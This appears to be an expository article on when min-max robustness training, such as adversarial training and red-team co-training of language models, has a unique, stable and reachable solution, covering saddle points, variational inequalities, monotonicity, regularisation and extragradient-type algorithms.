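# When min-max robustness training has a unique, reachable solution

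## What does it mean to solve a min-max training problem?

A min-max problem is an optimisation problem with two players who pull in opposite directions. One chooses x to make a quantity f(x, y) small, and the other chooses y to make the same quantity large:

min over x of max over y of f(x, y)

A solution is an x whose worst-case loss, over all permitted y, is as small as possible. Game theorists call this problem a two-player zero-sum game, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and the theory goes back to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann. In machine learning, x usually stands for the weights of a model and y for something that could go wrong, such as a tampered image or a hostile prompt. This approach is attractive because a small loss for the worst permitted y guarantees a small loss for every permitted y. But a training run provides that guarantee only if it solves the problem,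 and "solve" can mean several things that are no longer equivalent once f is complicated.

### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, which can give a wrong answer after a change to the image too slight for a person to notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed training against such changes directly. For each training image, an opponent picks the perturbation that makes the loss largest from a fixed set of small perturbations. Training then adjusts the network weights to minimise the average of these worst losses.

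Red-team co-training replaces the perturbation with a second language model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Self-RedTeam. An attacker writes prompts, a defender answers them, and a reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it.

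Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to fit a language model to people's preferences. Developers fit a reward model to human comparisons of answers, then train the policy (the model's probability distribution over outputs) to earn high reward without moving far from a reference policy. Robust versions add an opponent, and they differ in what the opponent controls:

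- **The reward.** Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let it pick the worst reward function that keeps a given correlation with the one the developers wrote down. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, it may distort the believed distribution of rewards, at a cost that grows with the distortion.
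- **A rival policy.** Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, pit two policies against each other, and the payoff is the probability that one policy's answer is preferable to the other's.
- **The data.** *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains against the worst data distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution.

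### Saddle points and the order of play

A best response is the choice that is optimal against a fixed opponent. When x* and y* are best responses to each other, the pair is a saddle point, also known as a Nash equilibrium:

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every permitted x and y.

A solution is usually defined as a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only its own choice, but such a pair may not exist. For example, let both players choose a number between 0 and 1, and let f(x, y) = (x − y)². The minimiser does best by matching the maximiser's number, and the maximiser does best by moving away, so for every pair of choices one of them gains by changing.

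If the minimiser commits first, the maximiser picks the end of the interval farther from x, so the loss is the larger of x² and (1 − x)². This is smallest at x = 1/2, so the min-max value is 1/4. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser can set x = y and make the loss 0 for any y, so the max-min value is 0. No saddle point exists, because the minimiser can lower the loss whenever x and y differ, and the maximiser can raise it whenever they are equal.

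Moving second never hurts, so max-min can never exceed min-max. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) proves that a saddle point exists exactly when the two values are equal and some choice attains each of them. *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (2025) gives a sufficient condition on f itself. A saddle point exists if f is continuous, convex in the minimiser's choice (it curves upwards or is flat) and concave in the maximiser's (it curves downwards or is flat), and both players choose from convex, closed and bounded sets with non-empty interiors. The function (x − y)² doesn't meet this condition because it curves upwards in y as well as in x.

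*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) points out that adversarial training is a sequential game in which the developer picks a classifier and the attacker then picks noise to defeat it. The target is therefore a global minimax point, the paper's term for an x that minimizes the worst-case value of f, paired with a y that is a best response to that x. Such a point exists for every continuous f on closed and bounded sets, with or without a saddle point. In the matching game, the global minimax points are x = 1/2 with y at either end.

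The order of moves is less settled for language models. Liu and colleagues write the Self-RedTeam objective with the attacker's choice on the outside, so the attacker in effect commits first. *MAGIC* (2026), a related attacker–defender scheme, treats that objective as a simultaneous-move game and contrasts it with its own sequential game. The order does not matter if a saddle point exists. Otherwise, a robustness claim has to be based on the min-max value, because attackers can study a released model before they act.

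The duality gap, or exploitability, measures how far a pair (x, y) is from a saddle point. It is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses:

gap(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)

The gap is zero exactly at a saddle point. If the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls such a pair an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. In the matching game, every pair has a gap of at least 1/4, even with the best possible x, so a gap that stays positive may be due to the game rather than poor training.

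A small measured gap can also be misleading, because computing it requires both best responses, and a search that misses the strongest attack underestimates the gap. Mądry and colleagues tested their attack by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The resulting losses clustered tightly, which they took as good evidence that gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They granted that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could still exist.

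### From gradients to a variational inequality

Gradient-based training works with local slopes. What it can hope to find directly is a first-order stationary point, where neither player can improve, to first order, by a small permitted move. Without constraints this means that both gradients vanish. It is convenient to stack them into one object, the game operator:

F(x, y) = (∇ₓf(x, y), −∇ᵧf(x, y))

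The second component of F has a minus sign because the second player maximizes f, so both players improve by stepping along −F. For f(x, y) = xy, F(x, y) = (y, −x), which is zero only at (0, 0). That point is a saddle point, since f is 0 whenever either player chooses 0. Kimiaei, Shabani and Breuß (2026), in *Subspace methods for min-max problems*, work with this unconstrained form, in which solving the game means solving F(z) = 0 for the pair z = (x, y).

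Constraints break the equation. Keep f(x, y) = xy, but let x range over [1, 2] and y over [−1, 1]. Since x is positive the maximiser picks y = 1, and the minimiser then picks x = 1. The solution is (1, 1), where F equals (1, −1) and is not zero; each player would like to go further and has hit a wall. The condition that covers both cases is the variational inequality: find a permitted point z* such that

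F(z*)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every permitted z.

At (1, 1) the left side is (x − 1) + (1 − y), which is never negative on the permitted set. When the permitted set has no boundary, the inequality holds in every direction only if F(z*) = 0, so the equation is a special case of the inequality. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (Wadia, Dandi and Jordan, 2024) gives a longer account of the construction, which covers games with any number of players.

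If f is convex in x and concave in y, and the permitted sets are convex, then any solution z* = (x*, y*) of the inequality is a saddle point. Setting y = y* in the inequality gives ∇ₓf(x*, y*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every permitted x. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, so f(x, y*) ≥ f(x*, y*). The same argument with signs reversed gives f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) for every permitted y, and these two conditions define a saddle point.

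Without the convex-concave assumption, the tangent argument no longer applies. The variational inequality still has a solution if F is continuous on a convex, closed and bounded set, as Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*. The proof uses the map that takes a step from z along −F(z) and projects the result back onto the set. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map has a fixed point, and any such point solves the inequality.

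That existence result guarantees little about robustness. In the matching game, both components of F equal 2(x − y), and the solutions of the variational inequality are all the points with x = y. None is a saddle point. A run that halts at (0.1, 0.1) has zero loss and zero gradient, yet an opponent who moves to y = 1 raises the loss to 0.81. The opponent's gradient is zero at y = 0.1 because its payoff is at a minimum there, although it is trying to maximize that payoff. The global minimax points, (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1), do not satisfy the inequality.

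Jin and colleagues give an unconstrained example, f(x, y) = sin(x + y). At each of its infinitely many stationary points, f curves the same way in x as in y, so none is even a local saddle point. Neural networks also fall outside the convex-concave case, since the classifier problem of Mądry and colleagues is non-convex in the weights and non-concave in the perturbation.

### Existence, uniqueness, stability and reachability

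Statements that a method "converges to the equilibrium" tend to conflate four questions: whether a solution exists, whether it is unique, whether it is stable under small changes to the problem, and whether the algorithm reaches it. The answer to any of these can be no, even in a toy game that otherwise seems well behaved.

Even a convex-concave game can lack a solution if the choices are unbounded. With f(x, y) = x − y on the whole plane, each player can always do better by decreasing its own variable, and F is (1, 1) everywhere, so it is never zero.

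A saddle point is not unique if f does not depend on part of a player's choice. Suppose the minimiser picks two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and f = x₁y. Then x₁ = 0 and y = 0 give a saddle point for every value of x₂. All saddle points of a game have the same value, so they all give the same worst-case loss against the opponent. But if x₂ controls how a model treats inputs that the opponent could not produce, two training runs can end with equally good robustness scores but behave differently on those inputs.

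A solution is stable if it moves only a little when the problem changes a little. Stability matters because developers train with a sample of data and an estimated reward model, so the f they optimize differs slightly from the one they care about. Take f(x, y) = εx − y², with x and y both in [−1, 1]. The only saddle point is (−1, 0) for any positive ε and (1, 0) for any negative ε, so a tiny change that flips the sign of ε moves the solution from one end of the interval to the other. Adding a penalty (μ/2)x², with μ > 0, removes this jump because the solution for small ε is then x = −ε/μ, which changes in proportion to ε. A problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and is stable.

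Reachability also depends on the algorithm. The game xy on the whole plane is well-posed in this sense, since adding terms ax + by only moves the saddle point to (−b, −a). Yet if both players take plain gradient steps at the same time, they spiral away from it. So monotonicity of F, which is equivalent to the convex-concave property for smooth min-max problems, does not guarantee that every algorithm converges. Safety claims about an equilibrium therefore depend on whether training can reach it. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of their red-team game gives a safe response to any prompt, but they acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice.

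### Which point does training return?

A convergence theorem may concern the last point an algorithm produces (the last iterate) or the average of all its points. The classical theorems concern the average. A player's regret is the amount by which the best fixed choice in hindsight would have beaten the player's actual choices. Cai and colleagues show that in a zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the duality gap of the average strategies after T rounds equals the players' total regret divided by T. The average strategies therefore approach equilibrium whenever total regret grows more slowly than T.

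The individual points need not converge. Suppose a run on f(x, y) = xy, with x and y both in [−1, 1], cycles through (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The gap in this game is |x| + |y|, so each of these points has a gap of 1, while their average, (0, 0), has a gap of 0.

Several alignment methods have guarantees that apply to the average of their policies. The theorem in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) bounds the duality gap of an equal mixture of all the policies from the run. *COMAL* (2024) groups that method with other self-play algorithms whose average converges but whose last iterate diverges. To use the mixture, a developer would have to keep every past policy and draw one at random for each answer. Wang and colleagues consider the storage and inference demands prohibitive. People instead deploy one network, normally the last iterate.

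Many language-model pipelines return a moving average of the weights, as Au and Block (2026) note in *Training for the Model You Return*, and this often improves the model. But averaging the weights is not enough to make a theorem about average play apply to the deployed network, because a network with averaged weights is not a mixture of policies. The classical argument bounds the average of the losses along the run, then uses Jensen's inequality to bound the loss at the average point, which requires convexity. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020) makes this objection to averaging in non-convex-non-concave training. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (2020) cites experiments with image generators in which averaging helped, but leaves open whether anyone can prove a benefit in that setting.

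## When does monotonicity guarantee exactly one solution?

Whether training returns its last iterate or an average, talk of "the" equilibrium makes sense only if there is exactly one. The standard sufficient conditions are inequalities on how the game operator F changes between two points. For all permitted z and z′, F is

- **monotone** if (F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) ≥ 0;
- **strictly monotone** if the same product is positive whenever z and z′ differ;
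- **strongly monotone** with constant μ > 0 if the product is at least μ|z − z′|², where |·| is ordinary Euclidean length.

With a single player who picks one number, F is the slope of the loss, and monotonicity means that the slope never falls as the number rises, which is equivalent to convexity. Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026), in *Learning Parametric Monotone Games*, treat monotonicity in games as the counterpart of convexity in ordinary optimisation. Wadia and colleagues also interpret monotonicity geometrically. If F(z*) = 0, setting z′ = z* in the first inequality shows that −F(z), the direction in which the players move, makes an angle of at most 90° with the direction from z to the solution. Under strong monotonicity the angle is always less than 90°.

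The game xy is monotone but not strictly monotone, because the inner product ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ is zero for every pair of points z and z′. The game x⁴ − y⁴ is strictly but not strongly monotone, because F = (4x³, 4y³) is almost flat near the origin. The game x²/2 + xy − y²/2 is strongly monotone with μ = 1.

### The Jacobian test

A differentiable F can be tested for monotonicity point by point, using its Jacobian J, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Bemporad and Tatarenko recall that, on the whole space, F is strongly monotone with constant μ exactly when the symmetric part (J + Jᵀ)/2 has no eigenvalue below μ at any point. Setting μ = 0 gives the test for plain monotonicity.

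With d = z − z′, the product (F(z) − F(z′))·d equals the average of d·Jd along the segment between the two points, and the antisymmetric part of J contributes nothing to d·Jd. So F is strictly monotone if the symmetric part of J has only positive eigenvalues everywhere. The converse fails. For the objective x⁴ − y⁴, F is strictly monotone even though its Jacobian is zero at the origin.

In a min-max problem, let H_x and H_y be the matrices of second derivatives of f in x and in y, and let C hold the mixed derivatives. Then

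J = [ H_x, C ; −Cᵀ, −H_y ]  and  (J + Jᵀ)/2 = [ H_x, 0 ; 0, −H_y ].

The coupling between the players cancels, however strong it is. F is therefore monotone exactly when H_x has no negative eigenvalues and H_y has no positive ones, which means f is convex in x and concave in y. The constant μ is the smaller of the two players' curvatures. In *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization*, Choudhury (2025) derives strong convexity in x from strong monotonicity without second derivatives, by comparing two points with the same y.

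In the matching game (x − y)², the symmetric part of the Jacobian has 2 and −2 on its diagonal. The −2 is the entry for the maximiser's variable, y, so no penalty on x can make the game monotone.

The inequality has to hold at every permitted point, so a single violation disproves monotonicity, but sampling makes it hard to confirm. One of Bemporad and Tatarenko's methods for fitting models of games to data penalises violations at sampled points, which they note cannot guarantee monotonicity elsewhere. Their alternative guarantees it everywhere by making F the sum of the gradient of a convex function and an affine map with an antisymmetric matrix. This construction covers every monotone quadratic game but not every monotone game, because it allows only a constant amount of rotation.

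### Minty and Rosen

Borwein (2010), in *Fifty years of maximal monotonicity*, traces the theory of monotone operators to George Minty, who introduced them to study electrical networks. Minty (1962), in *Monotone (nonlinear) operators in Hilbert space*, proved the first major theorem, that if F is continuous and monotone on the whole space, the equation F(z) + z = b has a solution for every b.

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, applied a condition of this type to games with any number of players and proved that every strictly concave game has a unique equilibrium. Rosen also used differential equations to model how each player's strategy changes away from equilibrium, and showed that in a strictly concave game the strategies converge to the equilibrium from any starting point.

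Rosen's condition is slightly more general than strict monotonicity. As restated in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026), it allows the components of F to be multiplied by fixed positive weights before taking the product. The weights can help when players' interests are partly aligned. They don't help in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's own block of second derivatives must still pass the test, and a positive weight doesn't change the sign of an eigenvalue.

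### Existence and uniqueness

Suppose F is continuous and the permitted set is non-empty, convex and closed. The number of solutions to the variational inequality then depends on the class of F and on whether the set is bounded.

| F is | Solutions on a bounded set | Solutions on an unbounded set | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| continuous only | at least one | possibly none | (x − y)² |
| monotone | a non-empty convex set | a convex set, possibly empty | xy |
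| strictly monotone | exactly one | at most one | eˣ − eʸ |
| strongly monotone | exactly one | exactly one | x²/2 + xy − y²/2 |

**Existence on a bounded set** does not require monotonicity. We already know from Brouwer's theorem that the map that steps along −F and projects back onto the set has a fixed point z*. If p is the projection of a point w, then (w − p)·(z − p) ≤ 0 for every permitted z, since otherwise a small move from p towards z would bring it closer to w. Because z* is a fixed point, we can take w = z* − F(z*) and p = z*. This gives F(z*)·(z − z*) ≥ 0, which is the variational inequality, so z* is a solution.

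The argument fails on an unbounded set, where even a monotone game may have no solution. For example, the game x − y is monotone but has no solution on the whole plane. Wadia and colleagues write that a convex constraint set guarantees a solution, but this needs an extra assumption, such as boundedness or strong monotonicity.

**Strict monotonicity rules out a second solution.** If z₁ and z₂ both solve the variational inequality, test each one against the other:

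F(z₁)·(z₂ − z₁) ≥ 0 and F(z₂)·(z₁ − z₂) ≥ 0.

Adding these inequalities gives (F(z₁) − F(z₂))·(z₁ − z₂) ≤ 0, which strict monotonicity permits only if z₁ = z₂. So there is at most one solution, but there may be none. For example, when f = eˣ − eʸ on the whole plane, F = (eˣ, eʸ) is strictly monotone but never zero, so no solution exists.

**Strong monotonicity gives existence as well.** Pick any permitted point z₀ and keep only the permitted points within distance R of it. This smaller set is bounded, so it contains a solution z_R of its own variational inequality, and testing z_R against z₀ gives F(z_R)·(z_R − z₀) ≤ 0. Combined with strong monotonicity,

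μ|z_R − z₀|² ≤ (F(z_R) − F(z₀))·(z_R − z₀) ≤ |F(z₀)| |z_R − z₀|.

So z_R lies within |F(z₀)|/μ of z₀ for every R. If R is larger than this bound, z_R lies strictly inside the ball, and a short enough step from z_R towards any permitted z stays in the ball. Therefore z_R also solves the original problem, and the solution is unique by the same argument as before.

**Plain monotonicity makes the solution set convex.** The key is an equivalent form of the variational inequality, in which F is evaluated at z and not at z*:

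F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every permitted z.

A solution z* satisfies this because monotonicity gives F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ F(z*)·(z − z*) ≥ 0. In the other direction, apply the inequality at the point z* + t(z − z*), divide by t, and let t shrink to zero; continuity then returns the variational inequality. For each fixed z, the new inequality is linear in z*, so it confines z* to a half-space. The solution set is the part of the permitted set that lies in all of these half-spaces, and such an intersection is convex. (The Minty condition, a relaxation of monotonicity used for harder problems, asks only that some z* satisfy this inequality.)

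A monotone problem therefore cannot have two isolated solutions. If two training runs end at different exact solutions, every point on the segment between them is also a solution. Without monotonicity, the points between two solutions may not be solutions. For example, the stationary points of sin(x + y) form infinitely many separate parallel lines.

None of these conditions is necessary for uniqueness, so a game that fails them may or may not have exactly one solution. For example, the game with payoff xy is not strictly monotone, but (0, 0) is its only solution on the whole plane.

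### How far an error can move the solution

Strong monotonicity also puts a number on stability. Suppose the true operator is F, strongly monotone with constant μ and with solution z_F, and training uses an approximation G with solution z_G. Test each solution against the other and add:

(F(z_F) − G(z_G))·(z_G − z_F) ≥ 0.

Adding (F(z_G) − F(z_F))·(z_G − z_F) to both sides, and then using strong monotonicity on the left, gives

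μ|z_G − z_F|² ≤ (F(z_G) − G(z_G))·(z_G − z_F) ≤ |F(z_G) − G(z_G)| |z_G − z_F|,

and therefore

|z_F − z_G| ≤ |F(z_G) − G(z_G)| / μ.

With μ = 0.5, an error of length 0.01 in the operator moves the solution by at most 0.02. G need not be monotone, and the bound depends on the error only at z_G, the point that training found.

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) applies a bound of this kind to a zero-sum game for choosing among AI agents, such as language models. Each player picks a probability distribution over agents, and the payoff is the margin by which people prefer one player's pick to the other's. The payoffs are estimated from incomplete human comparisons, so they contain errors. A penalty with curvature κ makes the equilibrium unique, and an error in the payoff matrix then moves the equilibrium by at most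 1/κ times the size of the error.

The bound applies to errors in gradients, but developers more often check a reward or loss model by its values. A small value error also limits how far the solution can move, though the bound is looser. If the approximate objective differs from f by at most δ everywhere, a saddle point of the approximation has a duality gap of at most 2δ in the true game. When f has curvature at least μ for each player, the gap at any z is at least (μ/2)|z − z_F|². This is because the players would gain at least (μ/2)|x − x_F|² + (μ/2)|y − y_F|² in total by each switching to their part of z_F, and their best responses would gain at least as much. Together, these bounds give |z − z_F| ≤ 2√(δ/μ). With μ = 1, a value error of 0.01 could move the solution by as much as 0.2.

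### From a residual to a distance

The same reasoning turns a quantity that one can compute at the current point into a limit on the remaining distance. On the whole space F(z*) = 0, so strong monotonicity gives μ|z − z*|² ≤ F(z)·(z − z*), and hence

|z − z*| ≤ |F(z)| / μ.

With constraints, F need not vanish at the solution. The usual replacement is the natural residual r(z), which is z minus the projection of z − F(z) onto the permitted set. It is zero exactly at solutions. Suppose F is also Lipschitz with constant L, so that it changes by at most L times the distance between two points. Let p = z − r(z) be the projected point. The projection property gives F(z)·(p − z*) ≤ r(z)·(p − z*), and the variational inequality gives F(z*)·(p − z*) ≥ 0. Subtracting and substituting for p,

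μ|z − z*|² ≤ (F(z) − F(z*))·(z − z*) ≤ (1 + L)|r(z)| |z − z*|,

so the distance is at most (1 + L)|r(z)|/μ.

Ma and colleagues prove a version of the bound for exploitability. In their game, the squared distance to equilibrium is at most 2/κ times the exploitability gap, so the strategy approaches equilibrium as the gap goes to zero. Using the bound requires the true gap or an overestimate of it, and an incomplete attack search gives neither.

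These bounds all divide by μ. When μ is zero, a point can have a small residual and still be far from the solution. For example, with the loss 0.01x on [−1, 1], the residual at x = 1 is only 0.01, but the solution is x = −1, at the far end of the interval.

### An ill-posed problem and its repair

In the game εx − y², the minimising player's loss is f = cx on [−1, 1], with c = ε, and its operator is the constant c. As c goes from 0.01 to −0.01, the operator changes by 0.02 and the minimiser jumps by 2, from −1 to +1. At c = 0 every point in the interval is a solution. Adding the penalty x²/2 makes the operator c + x, which is strongly monotone with μ = 1, and the minimiser becomes −c. The same change in c now moves the minimiser by 0.02, the most that the stability bound allows.

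Ma and colleagues describe the same jump for two agents. If 50.1% of people prefer agent A to agent B, the unregularised equilibrium gives A all the probability. If the share falls to 49.9%, B gets all of it. With a penalty of (κ/2)|π|², where π is the vector of the two probabilities and m is A's winning margin (0.002 at 50.1%), A's probability is 1/2 + m/(2κ), as long as that lies between 0 and 1. For κ = 0.1, A gets 51% in the first case and 49% in the second.

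### The price of regularisation

Adding x²/2 is a case of Tikhonov regularisation, which adds (β/2)|x − x₀|² to f and subtracts (β/2)|y − y₀|², for an anchor z₀ = (x₀, y₀) and a strength β > 0. The operator becomes F(z) + β(z − z₀). If F is monotone, the new operator is strongly monotone with constant β, so there is exactly one solution z_β. KL regularisation of a policy is similar, with the reference policy as the anchor and KL divergence in place of squared distance.

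But z_β solves a changed problem. Rudomanov, Fomin and colleagues (2026), in *Descending Everest, Part III*, give a simple limit on the change. If z* is any solution of the original problem, monotonicity implies that z_β is no farther from the anchor than z* is. On the whole space F(z_β) = −β(z_β − z₀), so

|F(z_β)| ≤ β|z* − z₀|.

The bound on the residual thus grows in proportion to β. For the game xy with anchor (1, 0), the true solution is (0, 0), and the regularised one is (β², β)/(1 + β²), which is about (0.01, 0.10) for β = 0.1 and (0.5, 0.5) for β = 1. If the anchor were (0, 0), the two solutions would be the same for every β.

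If the original problem has many solutions, z_β approaches the one nearest the anchor as β shrinks. The regularised problem then has a unique solution because the developer's choice of anchor selects one, and nothing in the original game makes that solution preferable to the others.

A weaker penalty reduces the bias but makes the solution less stable. For cx with c = ±0.01, a penalty of strength 1 puts the minimiser at ∓0.01, strength 0.1 puts it at ∓0.1, and strength 0.01 restores the original jump between −1 and 1. In general, an operator error of size δ can move the regularised solution by up to δ/β. On a bounded set, the duality gap of z_β in the original game is at most (β/2)(D_x² + D_y²), where D_x and D_y are the largest distances the players can move from the anchor.

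The bias in the minimiser can be much larger than the bias in the loss. With c = 0.01 and strength 1, the minimiser is 0.99 away from the true one, but its loss is only 0.0099 higher. This bias is small if only the worst-case loss matters, but large if someone wants to know which model training will produce.

Ma and colleagues tested how the penalty affects solutions on simulated preferences from three voters, scoring each solution by its exploitability in the original, unregularised game. They found no significant change for penalty strengths up to 0.01 and slightly worse performance above that. Zhang and Mazumdar extend regularisation to games in which the players' interests need not be opposed. They make each player averse to risk and limit how sharply it responds to payoffs. With enough of both, the game becomes monotone whatever the payoffs are. Its unique equilibrium is for these modified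 players and need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The danger is greatest when the original problem is not monotone, because the penalty must then outweigh the curvature that breaks monotonicity. In the matching game on [0, 1], subtracting (3/2)y² from the loss (x − y)² makes it strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, with μ = 1, and the only saddle point is (0, 0). Yet in the original game x = 0 has the highest worst-case loss of any x, because an opponent can play y = 1 and cause a loss of 1. Moving the penalty's anchor to y = 1/2 moves the saddle point to (1/2, 1/2), and x = 1/2 happens to be the true min-max choice. However, the original loss at that saddle point is 0, while an unpenalised opponent can still cause a loss of 1/4.

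## Which algorithms reach the solution, and how fast?

Strong monotonicity gives a game exactly one solution, but a training algorithm still has to find it. The obvious algorithm fails even on xy, whose only saddle point is (0, 0), and small changes to the update repair it. Write zₖ for the pair of choices after k steps, η for the step size and L for the Lipschitz constant of F. Without constraints, the four main methods are:

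- **Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent:** zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(zₖ).
- **Extragradient** (Korpelevich, 1976): take a trial step ẑₖ = zₖ − ηF(zₖ), then step from the original point, zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(ẑₖ).
- **Optimistic gradient** (Popov, 1980): zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − 2ηF(zₖ) + ηF(zₖ₋₁).
- **Anchored extragradient:** add βₖ(z₀ − zₖ), a pull towards the starting point, to both lines of extragradient. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, proposed this method with βₖ = 1/(k + 2).

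Most of the computation goes into evaluating F, which for neural networks takes a forward and a backward pass to get both players' gradients. Descent-ascent needs one evaluation per step. Extragradient needs two, and so does its anchored version, which also keeps a copy of the starting point. The optimistic method needs one new evaluation and stores the previous one. With constraints, extragradient projects both the trial point and the new point back onto the permitted set. Unlike all four methods, adversarial training of classifiers usually runs several attack steps before each step on the weights, which approximates solving the inner maximisation first.

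### Ten steps on xy

Since F(x, y) = (y, −x), descent-ascent with η = 0.5 moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) and then to (0.75, 1). *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by exactly 1 + η². Here the distance grows by a factor of √1.25 ≈ 1.118 per step. With a smaller η, the iterates still diverge, but more slowly.

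Extragradient uses (1, 0.5) only as a trial point. It evaluates F there, which gives (0.5, −1), and uses that value to step from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.5). The squared distance to the solution is now 0.8125, which matches the general factor 1 − η² + η⁴, so each step multiplies the distance by √0.8125 ≈ 0.901.

| Method | New evaluations of F per step | Distance after 10 steps | Distance after 100 steps |
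|---|---|---|---|
| Descent-ascent | 1 | 3.05 | about 70,000 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| Optimistic gradient | 1 | 0.24 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Anchored extragradient | 2 | 0.15 | about 0.02 |

The optimistic run sets z₋₁ = z₀, so its first step is the same as that of descent-ascent, and the distance rises to 1.118 before it falls. The anchored run is ahead after ten steps and far behind after 100, because the pull towards the start fades only like 1/k. (Its step of 0.5 is also larger than the constant step of 1/8 for which Yoon and Ryu prove convergence when L = 1.)

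Here, descent-ascent spirals outwards so fast that even the average of its points diverges, as Gidel and colleagues show. If the players instead take turns, with y's update using the new x, the points stay on the ellipse x² − xy/2 + y² = 1. They never converge, but their average does. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) shows that descent-ascent can converge if it takes some steps backwards.

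### Why the trial step turns the spiral inward

In the game xy, the players move in the direction −F(z) = (−y, x), which is perpendicular to the line from the solution to z. Each step therefore follows a tangent to a circle around the solution and ends outside that circle. By Pythagoras, each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 + η².

The direction of motion changes from (0, 1) at the starting point (1, 0) to (−0.5, 1) at the trial point (1, 0.5). Extragradient applies the second direction at the starting point, where its leftward part points toward the solution. For a general z, the new point is (1 − η²)z plus a move of length η|z| perpendicular to z. The inward part of the step outweighs the perpendicular part, bringing the point closer to the solution, only if η < 1. At η = 1 the distance stays the same, and for larger steps it grows.

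*A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) explains both methods as approximations of the proximal point method, zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(zₖ₊₁), which evaluates F at the new point. On xy, this method shrinks the distance to the solution for every η, and at η = 0.5 each step multiplies it by 0.894. Each proximal step solves the game with a Tikhonov penalty of strength 1/η anchored at the current point. Because the anchor moves with the iterate, the penalty does not bias the final solution. Extragradient avoids having to solve a game at every step and loses little accuracy. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues, 2020) proves that its new point differs from the proximal one by at most η²L² times the length of the proximal step.

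The inward turn is not special to xy. For any monotone F with a solution F(z*) = 0, expand the square after one extragradient step:

|zₖ₊₁ − z*|² = |zₖ − z*|² − 2ηF(ẑₖ)·(zₖ − z*) + η²|F(ẑₖ)|².

Split zₖ − z* into (ẑₖ − z*) + (zₖ − ẑₖ). Monotonicity makes F(ẑₖ)·(ẑₖ − z*) non-negative, and zₖ − ẑₖ is ηF(zₖ), so

|zₖ₊₁ − z*|² ≤ |zₖ − z*|² + η²|F(ẑₖ) − F(zₖ)|² − η²|F(zₖ)|².

The trial point is η|F(zₖ)| away from zₖ, so F changes by at most Lη|F(zₖ)| between them. This gives

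|zₖ₊₁ − z*|² ≤ |zₖ − z*|² − η²(1 − η²L²)|F(zₖ)|².

If η < 1/L, the distance falls at every step until F(zₖ) = 0. The bound is exact on xy, where it gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.8125. The proof uses monotonicity only to compare ẑₖ with the solution, so the weaker Minty condition would be enough. Some condition is necessary, though. Alomar and Chavdarova (2024), in *On the Hypomonotone Class of Variational Inequalities*, construct a non-monotone operator on which extragradient diverges for every step size.

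### Rates and what they measure

Convergence rates are comparable only if they use the same measure of error. In the table, T is the number of steps, ε is the target error and κ = L/μ is the condition number of a strongly monotone problem. The table omits constants.

| Problem | Method | Point returned | Guarantee | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | Descent-ascent | last | κ² log(1/ε) steps | squared distance |
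| Strongly monotone | Extragradient, optimistic | last | κ log(1/ε) steps | squared distance |
| Monotone | Descent-ascent | last | none; can diverge | – |
| Monotone, bounded set | Descent-ascent | average | 1/√T | duality gap |
| Monotone | Extragradient, optimistic | average | 1/T | duality gap |
| Monotone | Extragradient, optimistic | last | 1/√T | duality gap; length of F |
| Monotone, no constraints | Anchored extragradient | last | 1/T | length of F |

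On an unbounded set the duality gap can be infinite. For the function xy, it is infinite everywhere except at the solution. In such cases researchers compute a restricted gap, in which each player can deviate only within a ball that contains the solution.

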